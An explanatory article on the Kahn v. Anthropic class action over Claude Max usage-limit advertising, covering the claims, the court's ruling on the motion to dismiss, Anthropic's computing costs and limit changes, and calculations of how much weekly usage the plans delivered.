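# The lawsuit over Claude Max usage limits (Kahn v. Anthropic)

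## What is the lawsuit about?

*Kahn v. Anthropic* is a proposed class action in the federal court in San Francisco about how Anthropic advertised subscriptions to Claude, its AI assistant. Anthropic sold its two most expensive individual subscriptions, the Max plans, as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro, the plan below them. Karl Kahn, who paid for both Max plans, sued on June 14, 2026. He reads the promise as covering the month he paid for and alleges that the Max plans gave far smaller multiples over a week or a month. Anthropic says that the multiples apply to each five-hour session of use and that its website told customers about the separate weekly limits.

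The two sides largely agree about sessions. Kahn's complaint is about the period that "20x more usage" applies to, which the phrase doesn't state. On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading". His *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, published by the legal database Justia, let some of the claims go forward and dismissed others. The plaintiffs haven't proved their claims yet, since a judge has to assume at this stage that the facts they allege are true.

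### Usage, the plans and the two limits

A model such as Claude uses computing power for all the text it reads or writes. Repairing a large program takes much more than answering a one-line question, because the model has to read the files and work through many steps. Running several such jobs at once multiplies the amount. "Usage" loosely means how much of this computing power a subscriber uses. Most of the heavy use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is included in the paid plans but not in the free version.

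Anthropic gives subscribers no fixed quantity of usage. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) by Vaca, Daffan, Conn and colleagues, Kahn's lawyers, quotes an Anthropic help page that describes the limit as a "conversation budget", which determines how many messages customers can send, or how long they can work with Claude Code, before having to wait. Subscribers can see what percentage of their weekly allowance they have used. According to the lawyers, they cannot see how large that allowance is in hours, queries or tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text). Buyers therefore had little information about what $200 a month would get them except the comparison with Pro.

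At the time of the suit, Pro cost $20 a month, or $17 a month if paid yearly. Max 5x cost $100 a month and Max 20x cost $200. (Anthropic renamed the Max plans at the end of October 2026.) On the sales page, customers could "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro", and the next screen showed the two Max plans side by side, with "Save 50%" next to Max 20x. Compared with Pro at $20, Max 5x cost five times as much for five times the usage, with no discount. Max 20x cost ten times as much for twenty times the usage, or half as much per unit of usage. Customers therefore save 50% over a month only if the multiples hold over a month. Kahn challenges the "Save 50%" claim as well as the 5x and 20x claims.

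Every paid plan has two usage limits. The session limit caps how much a subscriber can use Claude in a five-hour window, and the weekly limit caps total use over seven days. Anthropic introduced the weekly limit in August 2025, about four months after it launched Max, according to Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026). A subscriber who reaches either limit can wait for it to reset or buy usage credits, which cover extra use at metered rates. When Anthropic announced the weekly limits by email in July 2025, it told Max 20x subscribers that they could buy more usage at "standard API rates", the prices it charges developers who connect their own programs to Claude.

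If a plan raises the session limit by more than the weekly limit, its subscribers can reach the weekly limit in fewer full sessions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pro allows 10 units of usage in a session and 200 in a week. Another plan has 20 times Pro's session limit but only six times its weekly limit, so it allows 200 units in a session and 1,200 in a week. Six is the weekly multiple that Kahn's lawyers calculate for Max 20x on one Claude model (for Max 5x they calculate 3.5). The Pro subscriber reaches the weekly limit after twenty full sessions, while the other subscriber reaches it after six, having done six times as much work. Tse likewise observes that, on the real plans, a Max subscriber may reach the weekly limit sooner than a Pro subscriber does, and a Max 20x subscriber sooner than one on Max 5x.

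### The parties and the claims

Kahn lives in Washington, D.C. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, has since joined him as a plaintiff. Kahn's lawyers are Monica Vaca and Kati Daffan of Vaca Daffan in Washington, and Elliot Conn, Colin Hector and Kira Patterson of Conn Law in San Francisco. The defendant, Anthropic PBC, is based in San Francisco. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose.

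In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of many with the same grievance. The action stays "proposed" until a judge certifies the class, which means approving the group and letting the named plaintiffs represent it. No judge has certified a class in this case. Kahn's original complaint proposed a class of everyone in the United States who had bought either Max plan on Claude.com or through Claude's desktop app since April 9, 2025. His lawyers believe this group numbers in the thousands, though only Anthropic has the records.

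At list prices, Kahn had paid roughly $800 for his two Max plans by the day he sued, before any adjustment for upgrading partway through a month. Few people would hire a lawyer over that amount, and his lawyers make this argument in asking the court to hear the claims together.

All the claims rest on California law, although a Washington resident brought them and a federal court is hearing them. Federal courts can hear a class action based on state law when more than $5 million is at stake, the class has at least a hundred members and at least one member is a citizen of a different state from the defendant. Under Anthropic's terms of service, California law governs disputes with subscribers, and courts in San Francisco hear them. Kahn's lawyers cite those terms to argue that California's consumer statutes protect buyers nationwide.

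Kahn's original complaint made five claims, three of them under statutes:

- The Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) bans a list of deceptive practices in sales to consumers.
- The False Advertising Law (FAL) covers untrue or misleading statements made to sell something.
- The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) reaches any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

The fourth claim is negligent misrepresentation, which means stating something false as fact without reasonable grounds for believing it. The fifth is breach of contract, on the theory that Anthropic agreed to supply the advertised multiples. Kahn asks for damages, restitution of money paid, an order against the advertising, his legal fees and a jury trial.

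### What Kahn and Smith say happened to them

Kahn subscribed to Pro on or around June 23, 2025, partly to use Claude Code for programming. As his use grew, he upgraded to Max 5x on or around January 5, 2026. He says he relied on the promise of five times Pro's usage. He then used Claude Code extensively, monitored his usage, and soon needed more than the plan allowed.

On or around April 21, 2026, he upgraded again, to Max 20x. He says he did so because of the larger multiple and the 50% saving. Within weeks he was reaching the weekly limit. He found that one full five-hour session could use 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate, the allowance would run out during the seventh full session, though a week has time for 33. He says that he had to stop work, ration it or pay for more usage, and that at times he did pay.

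Kahn claims that he overpaid for both plans. His lawyers say only that he "may not have purchased" Max 20x had he known the truth.

The timing of Kahn's purchases could help Anthropic's defense. He was a Pro subscriber around July 28, 2025, when Anthropic emailed its customers that weekly limits were coming, and he bought both Max plans months after those limits took effect. If he read the email to Pro subscribers, he knew that some kind of weekly cap existed. His lawyers point out that Anthropic sent a different email to each plan's subscribers, with estimated weekly hours for that plan alone. A Pro subscriber could learn from it roughly how many hours Pro allowed, but not how much more Max allowed.

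According to Tse, Smith had to "ration or postpone usage" and change how he worked after upgrading to Max 5x. The alleged shortfall is smaller on that plan (3.5 times instead of 5) than on Max 20x (6 times instead of 20).

### The course of the case

Kahn's lawyers filed the complaint on June 14, 2026. Anthropic declined to comment at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage*.

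They filed an amended complaint on July 20, thirty-six days after the original. The CLRA requires a consumer to warn a business and wait thirty days before claiming damages under it, and Kahn had not yet sent the warning when he sued. His original CLRA claim therefore asked only for legal fees and an order against the advertising, and he said he would add damages later. The timing of the amended complaint fits that plan.

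Smith had meanwhile filed his own case. In August the court ruled that it was related to Kahn's, but declined to relate two others. In this court, related cases go before the same judge, so that different judges don't repeat the work or reach conflicting results, but the cases stay separate. Kahn and Smith went further and joined their cases by filing a consolidated complaint, a single document setting out both men's claims. By then the claims included a sixth, breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which is an unwritten duty in every contract not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for.

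The "new" class action that Engadget described, following a report in The Verge, was almost certainly the consolidated complaint in Kahn's case. Engadget said that a group of Claude users had filed it on September 8, and distinguished it from the suit that a single subscriber had brought in June. But Engadget named Monica Vaca as a lawyer for the plaintiffs, and Vaca had represented Kahn from the start. The technology site tbreak called the filing an "expanded class-action complaint", which fits a consolidated complaint. The court's numbering fits too, since the consolidated complaint is entry 37 in the record of Kahn's case and entry 39 is the motion with which Anthropic responded to it in September.

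That response was a motion to dismiss, which asked Tse to throw out all six claims at the outset. In deciding such a motion, the judge hears no witnesses and weighs no evidence. He takes the facts in the complaint as true, reads them in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs, and decides whether they would support a valid claim. According to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, Anthropic told the court that the subscribers were ignoring the actual wording of its promises and called the case a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception".

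Tse granted the motion in part on November 6. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, relayed the outcome from the legal news service Courthouse News. The claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go forward, as does Smith's CLRA claim. Tse dismissed the FAL and UCL claims. He also dismissed Kahn's CLRA claim because Kahn gave too little detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Tse rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits in the middle of billing periods.

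Tse writes in the order that reasonable customers would plausibly expect 5 or 20 times Pro's usage per month, and then adds, "But they don't", meaning that they don't get it. For the size of the weekly allowances, he cites the plaintiffs' own table of calculations, which he had to accept for the purposes of the motion. His remark is therefore not a finding against Anthropic, although it reads like one, and Anthropic can still contest the numbers later with evidence.

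Tse allowed the plaintiffs to amend and refile the claims he dismissed. Kahn could, for example, try to revive his CLRA claim by describing his use of Claude more fully. If the plaintiffs do not amend, the case continues on the surviving claims, and Anthropic must respond to each allegation behind them. The court has not yet decided whether Kahn and Smith may sue on behalf of others.

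## Why does Anthropic limit subscribers' usage, and how have the limits changed?

Anthropic charges Pro and Max subscribers a flat monthly fee, but its own costs rise with every request. The session and weekly limits cap how much each subscriber can use Claude, and therefore how much Anthropic spends on serving them. Since Max went on sale in April 2025, Anthropic has changed these limits several times, mostly when it ran short of computing capacity or obtained more.

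### A fixed fee and a rising cost

A flat fee works well when usage doesn't vary too much between customers, or when extra use costs the seller little. The seller can then cover its costs because light users pay for heavy ones. Chat assistants came fairly close to meeting the first condition, because having to read each answer and type the next question limits how much even a keen user can do in a day.

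Coding agents removed that natural ceiling. A subscriber gives a task to Claude Code, which then calls the model repeatedly without further instructions. It reads files, edits them, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. At each step the model processes the work so far plus anything new, so a long job uses far more computing power than the length of the final answer suggests. The job can run for hours while the subscriber does something else, including starting more jobs.

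The *Class Action Complaint* quotes July 2025 emails in which Anthropic warned that people running several copies of Claude Code in parallel would reach their limits sooner. Anthropic's estimates of weekly use on Max 20x went well above the 168 hours in a week, which is possible only if some subscribers run copies in parallel.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, includes figures for business customers who pay by the amount they use. Those who don't write code are light users, averaging under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A programmer running several agents can use that much in a day.

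Anthropic also limits usage because its computing capacity is limited. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI companies often have to buy computing power before they know how much customers will want. They pay for idle machines if they buy too much, and paying customers run into limits and outages if they buy too little. When all the machines are in use, one subscriber's overnight job takes capacity that another subscriber could have used. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore sell several plans with different usage limits. VentureBeat explained that this lets heavy users pay for the computing power they need without making lighter users pay for it too.

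### What one heavy subscriber used

In a July 2025 announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied to a blog, Anthropic gave the extreme example of a user who had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". That means at least $20,000, presumably at the metered prices Anthropic charges developers.

Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written by Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. If an agent reads nine tokens for every one it writes, a million tokens cost $21, with $13.50 for the 900,000 read and $7.50 for the 100,000 written. At that price, $200 buys about 9.5 million tokens. $20,000 worth of usage takes about 950 million tokens, or 32 million a day for a month. The actual number of tokens could be higher, because Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently processed.

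Anthropic didn't say how long this user took to reach that usage. Max had been on sale for less than four months, so the user had paid at most four monthly fees, or $800. The usage was worth at least 25 times what the user had paid, and at least 100 times if it all fell within one month.

Metered prices include a profit margin, so serving this user cost Anthropic less than $20,000. The securities filing allows a rough estimate of how much less. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, a Fortune article on the filing by Sebastian Herrera and Jeremy Kahn (2026; this Kahn is a journalist, not the plaintiff). That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which matches the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check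 for Skeptics*.

Serving customers cost Anthropic much more per dollar of revenue a year earlier. Revenue had since grown by 1,300% and the cost of serving customers by only 135%. Those growth rates imply that Anthropic took in about $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent about $1.02 billion on serving customers, or 88 cents per dollar. Providing $20,000 of usage would have cost the company about $17,600 at the 2025 rate and about $3,000 at the 2026 rate. Both rates are averages over all customers, metered and subscribed, so they can only indicate a range. Even $3,000 is several times the most that the user could have paid.

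At the same rates, a more typical subscriber paying $200 could have used about $230 worth of Claude at metered prices in early 2025 before Anthropic lost money, and about $1,300 worth in early 2026. If these estimates are even roughly right, many heavy users who lost Anthropic money in 2025 would have been profitable a year later. The company still had to limit their usage in 2026 because it was short of machines.

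### Why there are two limits

The session limit mainly smooths out peaks in demand. With only a weekly limit, every subscriber could use a whole week's allowance on Monday morning. Anthropic would need enough machines to handle that morning's work, and most of them would be idle by Thursday. A cap on each five-hour window spreads the same work over more of the week.

But a session limit does little to control a subscriber's total usage. A person who fills two windows every working day uses ten a week, while an agent that never stops can fill 33, more than three times as many, without ever exceeding the session limit. A weekly limit caps that total, and therefore how much any one subscriber can cost Anthropic. If Anthropic sets it high enough, it has little effect on people who work office hours.

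Anthropic can also change the two limits separately. It has lowered the session limit at busy times of day without reducing what subscribers get over a week. On October 30, 2026, it dropped the session limit for most subscribers to the former Max 20x plan and kept only the weekly limit, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

The main changes up to the summer of 2026 were these:

| Date | Session limit | Weekly limit |
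|---|---|---|
| August 28, 2025 | No change | Introduced, with a separate cap for Opus 4 |
| March 13–28, 2026 | Doubled outside weekday peak hours | No change announced |
| March 26, 2026 | Reduced during weekday peak hours | No change |
| May 6, 2026 | Doubled in Claude Code, and peak-hour reduction removed there | No change announced |
| May 13 – July 19, 2026 | No change | Raised by 50% in Claude Code |

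### The launch of Max, April 2025

Anthropic launched Max on April 9, 2025, saying that the most common request from its most active users was for more access to Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing the Max Plan* (2025) already used the wording that Kahn challenges, "5x more usage than Pro" and "20x more usage than Pro". It also promised "up to 20x higher usage limits". None of these phrases named a time period. The company recommended the $100 plan to frequent users and the $200 plan to people who worked with Claude daily on most of their tasks.

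Press coverage at the time was no more specific. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025), Anthropic said the $100 plan would let customers send five times as many queries as Pro, and the $200 plan would offer 20 times as much usage.

The missing time period mattered less then than later. When Anthropic announced the weekly limit in July, the only existing limit it listed was the one that reset every five hours. If that was the only cap, a plan that allowed 20 times as much usage as Pro in each five-hour window also allowed 20 times as much over a week or a month, provided the Max and Pro subscribers filled the same number of windows.

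### The weekly limit, July and August 2025

By July 2025, before any weekly limit existed, subscribers were already complaining. According to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025), many developers on the $200 plan were cut off after a few requests, with no explanation from the company. The complaints lasted for weeks.

Anthropic responded on July 28 by announcing weekly limits that would start a month later. In its email, which a reader posted to the forum Hacker News as *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, the company gave several reasons. It said Claude Code had grown faster than anything it had seen before. It also said some customers were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access, while others followed the rules but ran Claude "24/7 in the background", which left less capacity for everyone else. In the announcement that Willison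 copied, Anthropic called such uses "remarkable" and wrote that it wanted to enable them, but that a few cases were very costly to support.

The change left the session limit unchanged and added two weekly caps. One covered all models combined and the other only Opus 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025). A separate cap made sense because Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4, which most subscribers used for everyday coding.

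Anthropic estimated that the weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. That figure covered Pro and Max subscribers together. The share of Max 20x subscribers affected may well have been higher, because people who pay $200 a month are more likely than most to be heavy users. Anthropic based the estimate on how people were using Claude in mid-2025. Agents can now work for much longer without help, so a subscriber who was nowhere near the limit in 2025 could reach it in 2026 by giving Claude Code longer jobs.

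Some developers objected immediately. VentureBeat pointed out that such limits could hinder experiments with long-running agents and work on large programs. One subscriber quoted in the *Class Action Complaint* asked why Max 20x came with only a few more weekly hours of Opus 4 than Max 5x, when the names implied four times as many: "At least I'd expect a doubling, since I'm paying twice as much."

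Kahn's case depends on this change. From August 28, the session and weekly multiples could differ, yet Anthropic kept the same wording. Its help page *How much does the Max plan cost?* describes Max 20x as providing "20 times more usage than the Pro plan", without mentioning sessions or weeks.

Kahn's lawyers quote other subscribers who noticed the difference after upgrading. One switched to Max 20x after almost a year on Max 5x and used half the weekly allowance in less than 36 hours. This subscriber felt that the weekly limit was about the same as before and that the larger sessions only let them reach it sooner. Another complained to Anthropic's support service and said its chatbot didn't help. The lawyers say that Anthropic didn't change its advertising after customers told it about the mismatch. They chose these complaints to support their case, so the quotations aren't evidence of how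 common the experience was.

### The shortage of spring 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic began setting different limits for busy and quiet hours. From March 13 to March 28 it doubled the five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours, which it defined as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time (5 to 11 a.m. Pacific). Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) presented this as a limited-time offer on the free, Pro and Max plans. The offer gave subscribers a reason to move their work to times when more machines were free.

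On March 26, before the offer had ended, an Anthropic employee, Thariq, explained on X that session allowances would now run out faster during the same peak hours, while the weekly limit stayed the same. Thariq wrote that about 7% of users would reach session limits they wouldn't have reached before, with Pro subscribers the most affected. The share was around 2% on Max 20x. PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that users had been complaining for days without an answer, and that the explanation came in a social media thread rather than an official statement.

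After the reduction, subscribers who could work in the evening could still use Claude as much over a week as before. Those who used it mainly on weekday mornings in the United States, or on weekday afternoons in Britain, got less. Two days later the off-peak offer expired, so allowances outside peak hours fell back to half their level during the offer.

Complaints about the limits grew. On March 31, according to corsummit's (2026) summary of The Register's reporting, Anthropic acknowledged that people were "hitting usage limits in Claude Code way faster than expected" and said it was investigating. The summary attributes the problem to a surge of new customers. Many people had deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in late February, and Claude had reached first place in Apple's US app store. Axios also reported in early April that Anthropic's server capacity wasn't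 keeping pace with demand. The end of the off-peak offer may also explain some of the complaints, since subscribers had just had doubled allowances for two weeks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had grown 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, against a plan for tenfold growth, according to Robo Rhythms' *Anthropic Doubled Claude Limits After May 2026 SpaceX Deal* (2026). The figure makes sense as an annual rate, because anything that triples every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year. It can't mean growth within the quarter, because revenue was about $4.7 billion in those three months, up from about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Even as an annual rate, growth on that scale would have left Anthropic with far fewer machines than it needed.

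Subscribers were also complaining that Claude Code's work had got worse. Anthropic's executives first attributed this to deliberate changes made to speed up responses and address feedback about token use. On April 23 the company published an account of three engineering mistakes that had caused the problem, Fortune (2026) reported. It also reset every subscriber's usage, which gave people a fresh start within the current period but didn't make either limit larger. Fortune expected the admission to add to speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Kahn had upgraded to Max 20x two days before the account was published.

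### More capacity, May to July 2026

Anthropic raised the limits on May 6, the day it announced a deal with SpaceX. The deal gave it all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, within a month. Most of the other capacity the company listed in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* was further off. Amazon was to supply nearly a gigawatt, about three times the power of Colossus 1, by the end of 2026, and capacity from Google and Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027. Amodei told a developer conference that the SpaceX deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

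Two of the changes that day affected subscribers. Anthropic doubled the five-hour session limit in Claude Code for Pro and Max, and it stopped reducing that limit during peak hours. It announced no increase in the weekly limit that day, but a week later it raised the weekly limit by 50%, again only for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes this increase as temporary. The company extended it once, to July 19, after which weekly limits were to return to their standard levels.

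When only the session limit doubles, each full session uses twice as much of the weekly allowance. If the allowance covered ten full sessions before, it now covers five. Raising the weekly limit by half brings the number to seven and a half, and it drops back to five when the offer ends. The subscriber never gets less in total than at the start and can do more in one session, but will see the weekly percentage rise faster during a full session. Kahn says he began reaching the weekly limit within weeks of his upgrade on April 21, a period that may include the doubling on May 6. Some of what he noticed could therefore come from an increase in his session allowance.

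These increases don't affect the comparison at the center of the lawsuit, because Anthropic applied the same percentages to Pro and both Max plans. Every usage multiple therefore stayed the same, both per session and per week. When Kahn sued on June 14, the weekly Claude Code allowances for his plan and for Pro were both 50% larger than usual.

Anthropic also planned to change which kinds of use counted toward the limits. From June 15, subscribers would draw on a separate pool of credit when they used its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents on top of Claude) or a command that runs Claude Code from a script. These are the easiest ways to keep Claude running unattended. Once the credit ran out, subscribers would pay prices similar to those for developers. vincent_s (2026), in *Anthropic Implements Usage Restrictions on Claude AI Tools, Signaling IPO Preparation*, saw the plan as a way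 to protect profit margins before the company sold shares.

### Scarce capacity in the securities filing

Anthropic's registration statement, filed on October 26, 2026, and updated a week later with third-quarter results, shows how expensive it is to obtain computing capacity quickly. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion in charges for a donation-matching program and $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments. Capacity bought this way "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts.

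Anthropic has signed many of those longer contracts. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion in the amended filing, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion before the amendment and expected the company to need more. But machines that arrive in later years won't relieve a shortage today. When subscribers run short, Anthropic can immediately buy expensive capacity, take capacity from some other use, or keep the limits where they are.

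Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent on serving customers. The capacity left for subscribers therefore depends partly on how the company divides its machines between serving current customers and developing future models. Subscribers also compete with businesses that pay for each token, which brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. When capacity is short, extra use by these businesses brings in more revenue, but extra use by subscribers who have already paid the monthly fee does not.

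## How much usage did the Max plans deliver?

The multiples of 5 and 20 are largely undisputed for a single session, but the evidence on weekly usage conflicts. Estimates that Anthropic emailed to subscribers in July 2025 imply only 3.5 and 6 times Pro's usage. In early 2026, a researcher worked out the limits from Anthropic's data and put Max 5x at about 8 times Pro's usage, more than Anthropic advertised.

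The evidence is more consistent on how the two Max plans compare with each other. Their names imply that Max 20x gives four times as much usage as Max 5x, but every available estimate of weekly usage puts the ratio between 1.1 and 2.5. The "Save 50%" label therefore looks harder to defend over a week than the 5x claim.

### The hours in the July 2025 emails

Anthropic described the new weekly limits in hours of work rather than messages or tokens. Its email to Max 20x subscribers, which Stark Insider (2025) reproduced, said most users wouldn't notice any difference. It gave one range of weekly hours for Sonnet 4, the everyday model, and another for Opus 4, the more capable one.

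The *Class Action Complaint* lists the Sonnet 4 figures from the three plans' emails side by side and calculates how many hours Max subscribers would have received if the advertised multiples had applied to weekly usage.

| Plan | Weekly hours in the email | Weekly hours at the advertised multiple | Weekly multiple of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 200–400 | 3.5 |
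| Max 20x | 240–480 | 800–1,600 | 6 |

The multiples are the same at both ends of the ranges. For Max 20x, 240 divided by 40 and 480 divided by 80 both equal 6. By these figures, Max 20x provides only 1.7 times as much usage as Max 5x.

Each subscriber received the email for only one plan, but Neowin published the hours for all three together that July. A buyer who looked for the comparison could have found it in the press, though not on Anthropic's sales page.

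For Opus 4, the emails promised most Max 5x subscribers 15–35 hours a week and most Max 20x subscribers 24–40. Max 20x cost twice as much but offered only 1.6 times as many hours at the low end and 1.1 times as many at the high end.

Kahn's lawyers also say that Max 20x gave "six to eight times" Pro's usage of Opus 4. This figure has weaker support, because Anthropic's email to Pro subscribers gave no hours for Opus. The lawyers assumed that Pro allowed one-fifth of the Max 5x hours, or 3 to 7 a week. The range for Max 20x was 24 to 40 hours a week, which is 8 times Pro's assumed hours at the low end (24 ÷ 3) and 5.7 times at the high end (40 ÷ 7).

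The assumption favors Anthropic in one respect, since it treats the 5x claim as true for Opus. If Max 5x gave only 3.5 times Pro's Opus hours, as the lawyers calculate for Sonnet, Pro's allowance would have been about 4.3 to 10 hours, and Max 20x would have given only 4 to 5.6 times as much as Pro.

But Pro subscribers may have had no Opus 4 allowance in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code with your Pro or Max Plan*, a help page from the summer of 2025, said that they could use Sonnet 4 with the coding agent but not Opus 4. The lawyers say that Anthropic did make Opus available on Pro, which could still be true of ordinary chat. But if Pro allowed no coding with Opus 4, it makes little sense to describe Max's allowance for it as a multiple of Pro's. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two Max plans.

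Claude Code's default settings made the weekly Opus cap more noticeable on Max 20x. To save usage, the program automatically switched from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4 partway through a session. According to Anthropic, the switch came at 20% of the session limit on Max 5x and 50% on Max 20x. If the session multiples held, those thresholds equaled one full Pro session on Max 5x and ten on Max 20x. A Max 20x subscriber who kept the defaults could therefore use ten times as much Opus per session as a Max 5x subscriber, but had at most 1.6 times as many Opus hours per week.

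### Did Max 20x save 50%?

The "Save 50%" label compares Max 20x with Max 5x. If one unit is the usage Pro provides in a month for $20, then at the advertised multiples Max 5x costs $20 per unit and Max 20x costs $10.

With the multiples from the emails, the Max plans cost more per unit than Pro instead of less. Max 5x costs about $28.60 per unit at 3.5 units. Max 20x costs about $33.30 per unit at 6 units, which is 17% more than Max 5x and 67% more than Pro. A subscriber who could accept a low usage limit would have gotten the most Sonnet 4 per dollar from Pro.

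Kahn's lawyers make the same point with prices per hour. They multiply each plan's weekly hours by 4.3, the approximate number of weeks in a month, and divide the monthly price by the result. For Max 20x at the low end, that is $200 divided by 1,032 hours, or about 19 cents an hour.

| Plan and model | Weekly hours | Price per hour in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Sonnet 4 | 40–80 | $0.05–$0.11 |
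| Max 5x, Sonnet 4 | 140–280 | $0.08–$0.16 |
| Max 20x, Sonnet 4 | 240–480 | $0.09–$0.19 |
| Max 5x, Opus 4 | 15–35 | $0.66–$1.55 |
| Max 20x, Opus 4 | 24–40 | $1.16–$1.93 |

The lawyers rounded every price down, which doesn't affect the argument. At matching ends of the price ranges, an hour of Opus 4 cost between 25% and 75% more on Max 20x than on Max 5x. Someone with a very large program to maintain, for example, would be near the low end of the range of hours on either plan, and would pay more per hour on Max 20x. The price ranges for the two plans overlap, but a Max 20x subscriber would pay less per hour than a Max 5x subscriber only if they were doing different kinds of work.

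Anthropic could answer that the label is accurate for session allowances. Max 20x costs twice as much as Max 5x and allows four times as much usage in each five-hour window, so the price relative to the session allowance is 50% lower. However, the label appeared next to a monthly price, and a subscriber who reaches the weekly limit can't keep using the larger session allowance.

### How 20 times per session becomes 6 times per week

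Kahn observed that one full Max 20x session could use 15% of his weekly allowance. Combined with the multiples from the emails, this gives a rough estimate of the usage each of the three plans delivered, measured here in full Pro sessions.

A full Max 20x session is 20 units. If that is 15% of the weekly allowance, the full allowance is about 133 units. Pro's weekly allowance is a sixth of that, or about 22 units, and the Max 5x allowance is 3.5 times Pro's, or about 78.

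| Plan | One full session | Weekly allowance | Full sessions in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1 unit | 22 units | 22 |
| Max 5x | 5 units | 78 units | 16 |
| Max 20x | 20 units | 133 units | 6.7 |

In this table, Max 20x gives twenty times as much usage as Pro per session (20 units against 1) and six times as much per week (133 against 22). The multiple a subscriber gets depends on how many sessions they fill. With five full sessions a week, Pro gives 5 units and Max 20x gives 100, which is the full advertised multiple. With ten, Pro gives 10 units and Max 20x reaches its weekly limit at 133, about thirteen times as much. The multiple falls to six only for someone who would fill at least 22 sessions on Pro, or 111 hours of a 168-hour week. On Max 5x, the full multiple of five lasts until the sixteenth session.

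The gap between the advertised usage and what the plans delivered therefore mattered mostly to people who used Claude very heavily, and it mattered sooner to Max 20x subscribers than to Max 5x subscribers. Kahn's lawyers could reply that people who pay $200 a month for extra usage are the ones likely to need it.

These figures are only illustrative, because they combine two sources from different times. The multiples date from July 2025 and describe Sonnet 4. Kahn's 15% dates from after his upgrade in April 2026, and his lawyers don't say which day or model it refers to. Anthropic changed its limits in between.

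Even before the weekly limits, Anthropic didn't promise Max subscribers an unlimited number of full sessions. In July 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* said subscribers could expect at least 225 short messages per session on Max 5x and 900 on Max 20x. It added that the company might restrict people who went over 50 sessions a month. Anthropic called the 50-session figure a flexible benchmark rather than a strict cutoff and said most users wouldn't approach it.

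Fifty sessions a month is between eleven and twelve a week. If Kahn's figure is right, Max 20x in spring 2026 allowed a little over half as many full sessions as the old guideline did. The size of a session may also have changed, so subscribers did not necessarily get half as much work done.

### How reliable are the hours?

The emails are good evidence in that Anthropic wrote them for its own customers, almost a year before the lawsuit, and had no reason to make its expensive plans look worse than they were. But they describe what "most" subscribers on each plan could expect, and as VentureBeat pointed out, Anthropic didn't say what the limits themselves were.

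The computing power used in an hour of Claude Code also varies with the size of the project and the number of copies running. The top figure for Max 20x, 480 hours, equals nearly three copies running nonstop for a week. Twenty times Pro's hours would have equaled between five and ten copies running nonstop.

Because hours vary in this way, Max 20x could give subscribers 20 times Pro's computing power but only 6 times the hours if they used about 3.3 times as much computing power per hour as Pro subscribers. For Max 5x, they would have to use 1.4 times as much. Some difference is likely, since people with bigger projects tend to buy bigger plans.

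The Sonnet ranges suggest, however, that Anthropic didn't estimate each plan's hours from how that plan's subscribers used Claude. The top of the range is exactly twice the bottom on all three plans, which would be unlikely if the figures came from three groups of real users. Anthropic more probably took one range for Pro and scaled it up by the ratio of the weekly allowances. If so, the multiples of 3.5 and 6 describe the allowances themselves. The Opus ranges don't follow this pattern, so the inference doesn't hold for Opus.

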